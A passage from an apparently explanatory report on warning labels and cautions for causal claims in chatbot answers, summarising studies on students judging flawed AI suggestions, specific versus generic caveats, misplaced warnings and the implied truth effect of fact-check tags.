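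A clear explanation may also discourage people from reading further. Of the people who saw only a percentage, 83 per cent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who got either kind of explanation.

### Asking readers for a reason

A chatbot could also make readers look for the weakness themselves. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tried this in a data science course at a US university. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight suggested improvements from GPT-4.1. The researchers designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. The main comparison involved 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion. About half also had to write a short reason for every decision.

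| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons required | 65% | 81% |
| Reasons required | 41% | 86% |

Requiring reasons cut acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points and did not significantly change acceptance of sound ones. Calculated from these averages, d′, a measure of how well students distinguished sound suggestions from flawed ones, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Both groups had also seen a general standing notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes, yet students accepted nearly two-thirds of the flawed suggestions.

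One of the flawed suggestions always included an illogical interpretation of the results the student might get. This was the closest thing to an unsupported causal claim in any of these trials. Students who had to give reasons accepted this suggestion less often (p = 0.026), and most of those who rejected it had spotted the faulty logic.

Tao and colleagues point out that the students who wrote reasons also spent longer on the task, and the extra time alone may have helped. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without. Having to justify each decision may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad. The researchers doubt that suspicion explains the whole result, because it would also have led students to accept fewer sound suggestions. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than usual, so the acceptance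 rates would not carry over to ordinary use.

Many of the reasons students gave were weak, such as "it's reasonable". Students who rejected a suggestion did not always know what was wrong with it. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up theory, and 18 students rejected it only because the theory contradicted their hypothesis or seemed irrelevant. Someone who judged causal claims this way would also reject well-supported ones they disagreed with.

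Asking people for reasons lets them use what they already know but gives them no new information. A reader who has practised finding alternative causes might think of self-selection when asked why they believe a claim about wellness programmes. Most other readers would need a warning that names it. A chatbot could hardly require written reasons after every answer, though it might do so before a high-stakes decision.

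### Four cautions on two causal answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether wellness programmes reduce sick leave. It answers that they do, because employees at one firm who joined the programme took two fewer sick days a year than those who did not. The firm and the figure are invented. The company could show this answer in four ways:

| Version | Text beside the answer |
|---|---|
| No caution | (nothing) |
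| Standing notice | "This AI can make mistakes. Check important information." |
| Slogan | "Correlation is not causation." |
| Specific caution | "Employees chose whether to join, and people who are rarely ill may have been more likely to. A trial that invited employees at random would show whether the programme itself reduces sick leave." |

Suppose someone else asks whether smoking causes lung cancer. The chatbot answers that it does, because smokers in seven large studies died of the disease at about 11 times the rate of non-smokers. The first three versions look the same as before. In the fourth, the chatbot displays no warning, because none of the alternative explanations can plausibly account for such a large difference.

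The next table gives predictions, not results.

| Version | Predicted effect on the wellness claim | Predicted effect on the smoking claim |
|---|---|---|
| No caution | Many readers believe it too strongly | Most readers believe it, as they should |
| Standing notice | Belief falls slightly or not at all | Belief falls slightly or not at all |
| Slogan | Belief falls, and some readers conclude that the programme doesn't work | Belief falls among some readers, who are then too doubtful |
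| Specific caution | Belief falls, and more readers conclude that an effect is possible but not shown | No caution appears, so belief stays high |

The standing notice should have little effect on the wellness claim because readers who check the two-day difference will find it correct. The slogan applies equally to both claims, so it should lower belief in both. Some readers may rule out a cause, as some students did in Stevens and colleagues' study.

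The prediction for the specific caution is the least certain. In news stories, caveats that gave a reason made the researchers seem only slightly less confident than bare calls for further research did. The main advantage of the specific caution may therefore be that it doesn't lower belief in the smoking claim, rather than that it lowers belief in the wellness claim much further. Even that advantage may be small, because most people already believe that smoking causes cancer and a slogan is unlikely to change their minds.

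Song and Baicker have already run the kind of trial recommended in the caution, and found no significant difference in absenteeism. A chatbot that can find this trial should report the result, which would give readers a reason to doubt the original conclusion and a better-supported one.

A chatbot should mention an alternative explanation only if it could plausibly account for the result, and deciding that requires judgment about the evidence. Smokers also chose to smoke, so a chatbot that mentioned self-selection whenever a study lacked random assignment would add a caution to the smoking answer that is true and specific but would mislead readers just as the slogan does.

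### When the system misjudges the evidence

A specific caution helps only if the system attaches it to the right claims. Okumura's study did not measure how often the models would attach one to a well-supported claim, because all the scenarios had weak evidence.

A fairly accurate system could still put most of its cautions on supported claims if unsupported claims are rare. Suppose it adds a caution to 60 per cent of unsupported claims and 10 per cent of supported ones. If 50 of every 100 claims are unsupported, 30 of its 35 cautions are on unsupported claims. If only 10 are unsupported, 9 of its 15 cautions are on supported claims. In the second case, if each caution is equally likely to make a reader reject the claim, the system causes more errors than it prevents.

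Misplaced warnings can do harm. The medical experiment placed hedges at random, and people followed 95 per cent of the AI's correct answers without an impersonal hedge, but only 83 per cent of those with one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, cites an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously attached misinformation labels made authentic content less credible.

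An incorrect warning may do more harm when it is specific than when it is vague. Readers can dismiss a general notice because it appears on every answer, but a warning about self-selection suggests that someone has examined the study. If the researchers assigned people at random, that warning is wrong, and most readers won't open the study to find out. None of these trials compared incorrect specific warnings with incorrect vague ones, so this is untested.

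Some evidence suggests that more informative warnings have stronger effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* also cites a study of Twitter in which warning labels generally did not change how people interacted with posts, though contextual or well-explained labels could reduce interaction. If explained warnings are also more persuasive on causal claims, they will help more when a claim is weak but do more harm when it is strong.

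### Undeserved credit for unmarked claims

When some claims carry warnings, readers may assume that the others have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found this with news headlines. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For about half of the participants, six of the false headlines were tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tags lowered the average rating of tagged headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. They also raised the average rating of untagged false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. These increases were about a third as large as the decrease for tagged headlines.

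In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. Some saw a much more visible "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. They would consider sharing 16.1 per cent of the stamped headlines, but 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false ones. A group that saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines.

Giving unmarked headlines more credit is partly reasonable. In the second experiment, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. But a false headline without a stamp gets the same benefit. People may also overestimate how much fact-checkers have checked. In the first experiment, 21.5 per cent of those asked thought that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines.

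The second experiment gives a rough estimate of the share of weak claims a system would need to catch. The stamps lowered sharing of marked false headlines by 13.7 points and raised sharing of unmarked ones by 6.4. If *t* is the share of false headlines that carry a stamp, total sharing of false headlines falls only when 13.7*t* is greater than 6.4(1 − *t*), so *t* must be above about 32 per cent. This assumes that both effects stay the same size whatever the value of *t*. Unmarked headlines would probably gain less credit if readers knew that fact-checkers had checked only a few.

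Labels on images can have a similar side effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI-generated images made people more willing to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images. The labels also made people more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled images.

The evidence from AI advice is less clear. Cabrera and colleagues report that notes on difficult items made people rely more on the AI for the other items, but that accuracy on those items did not differ significantly between people who saw the notes and people who had the AI without them.

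Marking well-supported claims as well may solve the problem. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", unstamped headlines no longer gained credit, and people were slightly less willing to share them than when no headlines were stamped. A chatbot could likewise add to the smoking answer that the link is too strong for any known confounder to explain. An answer with neither a caution nor an endorsement would then be one the system had not assessed. However, a mistaken endorsement would encourage people to believe an unsupported claim, so this remedy also depends on the system judging the evidence correctly.

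Unmarked causal claims might gain less credibility than unmarked headlines. Participants in these experiments saw a series of two dozen or more headlines, so they could easily notice which ones had no stamp. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question about wellness programmes may never have seen it give a warning, and so would have no reason to infer anything from the absence of one.
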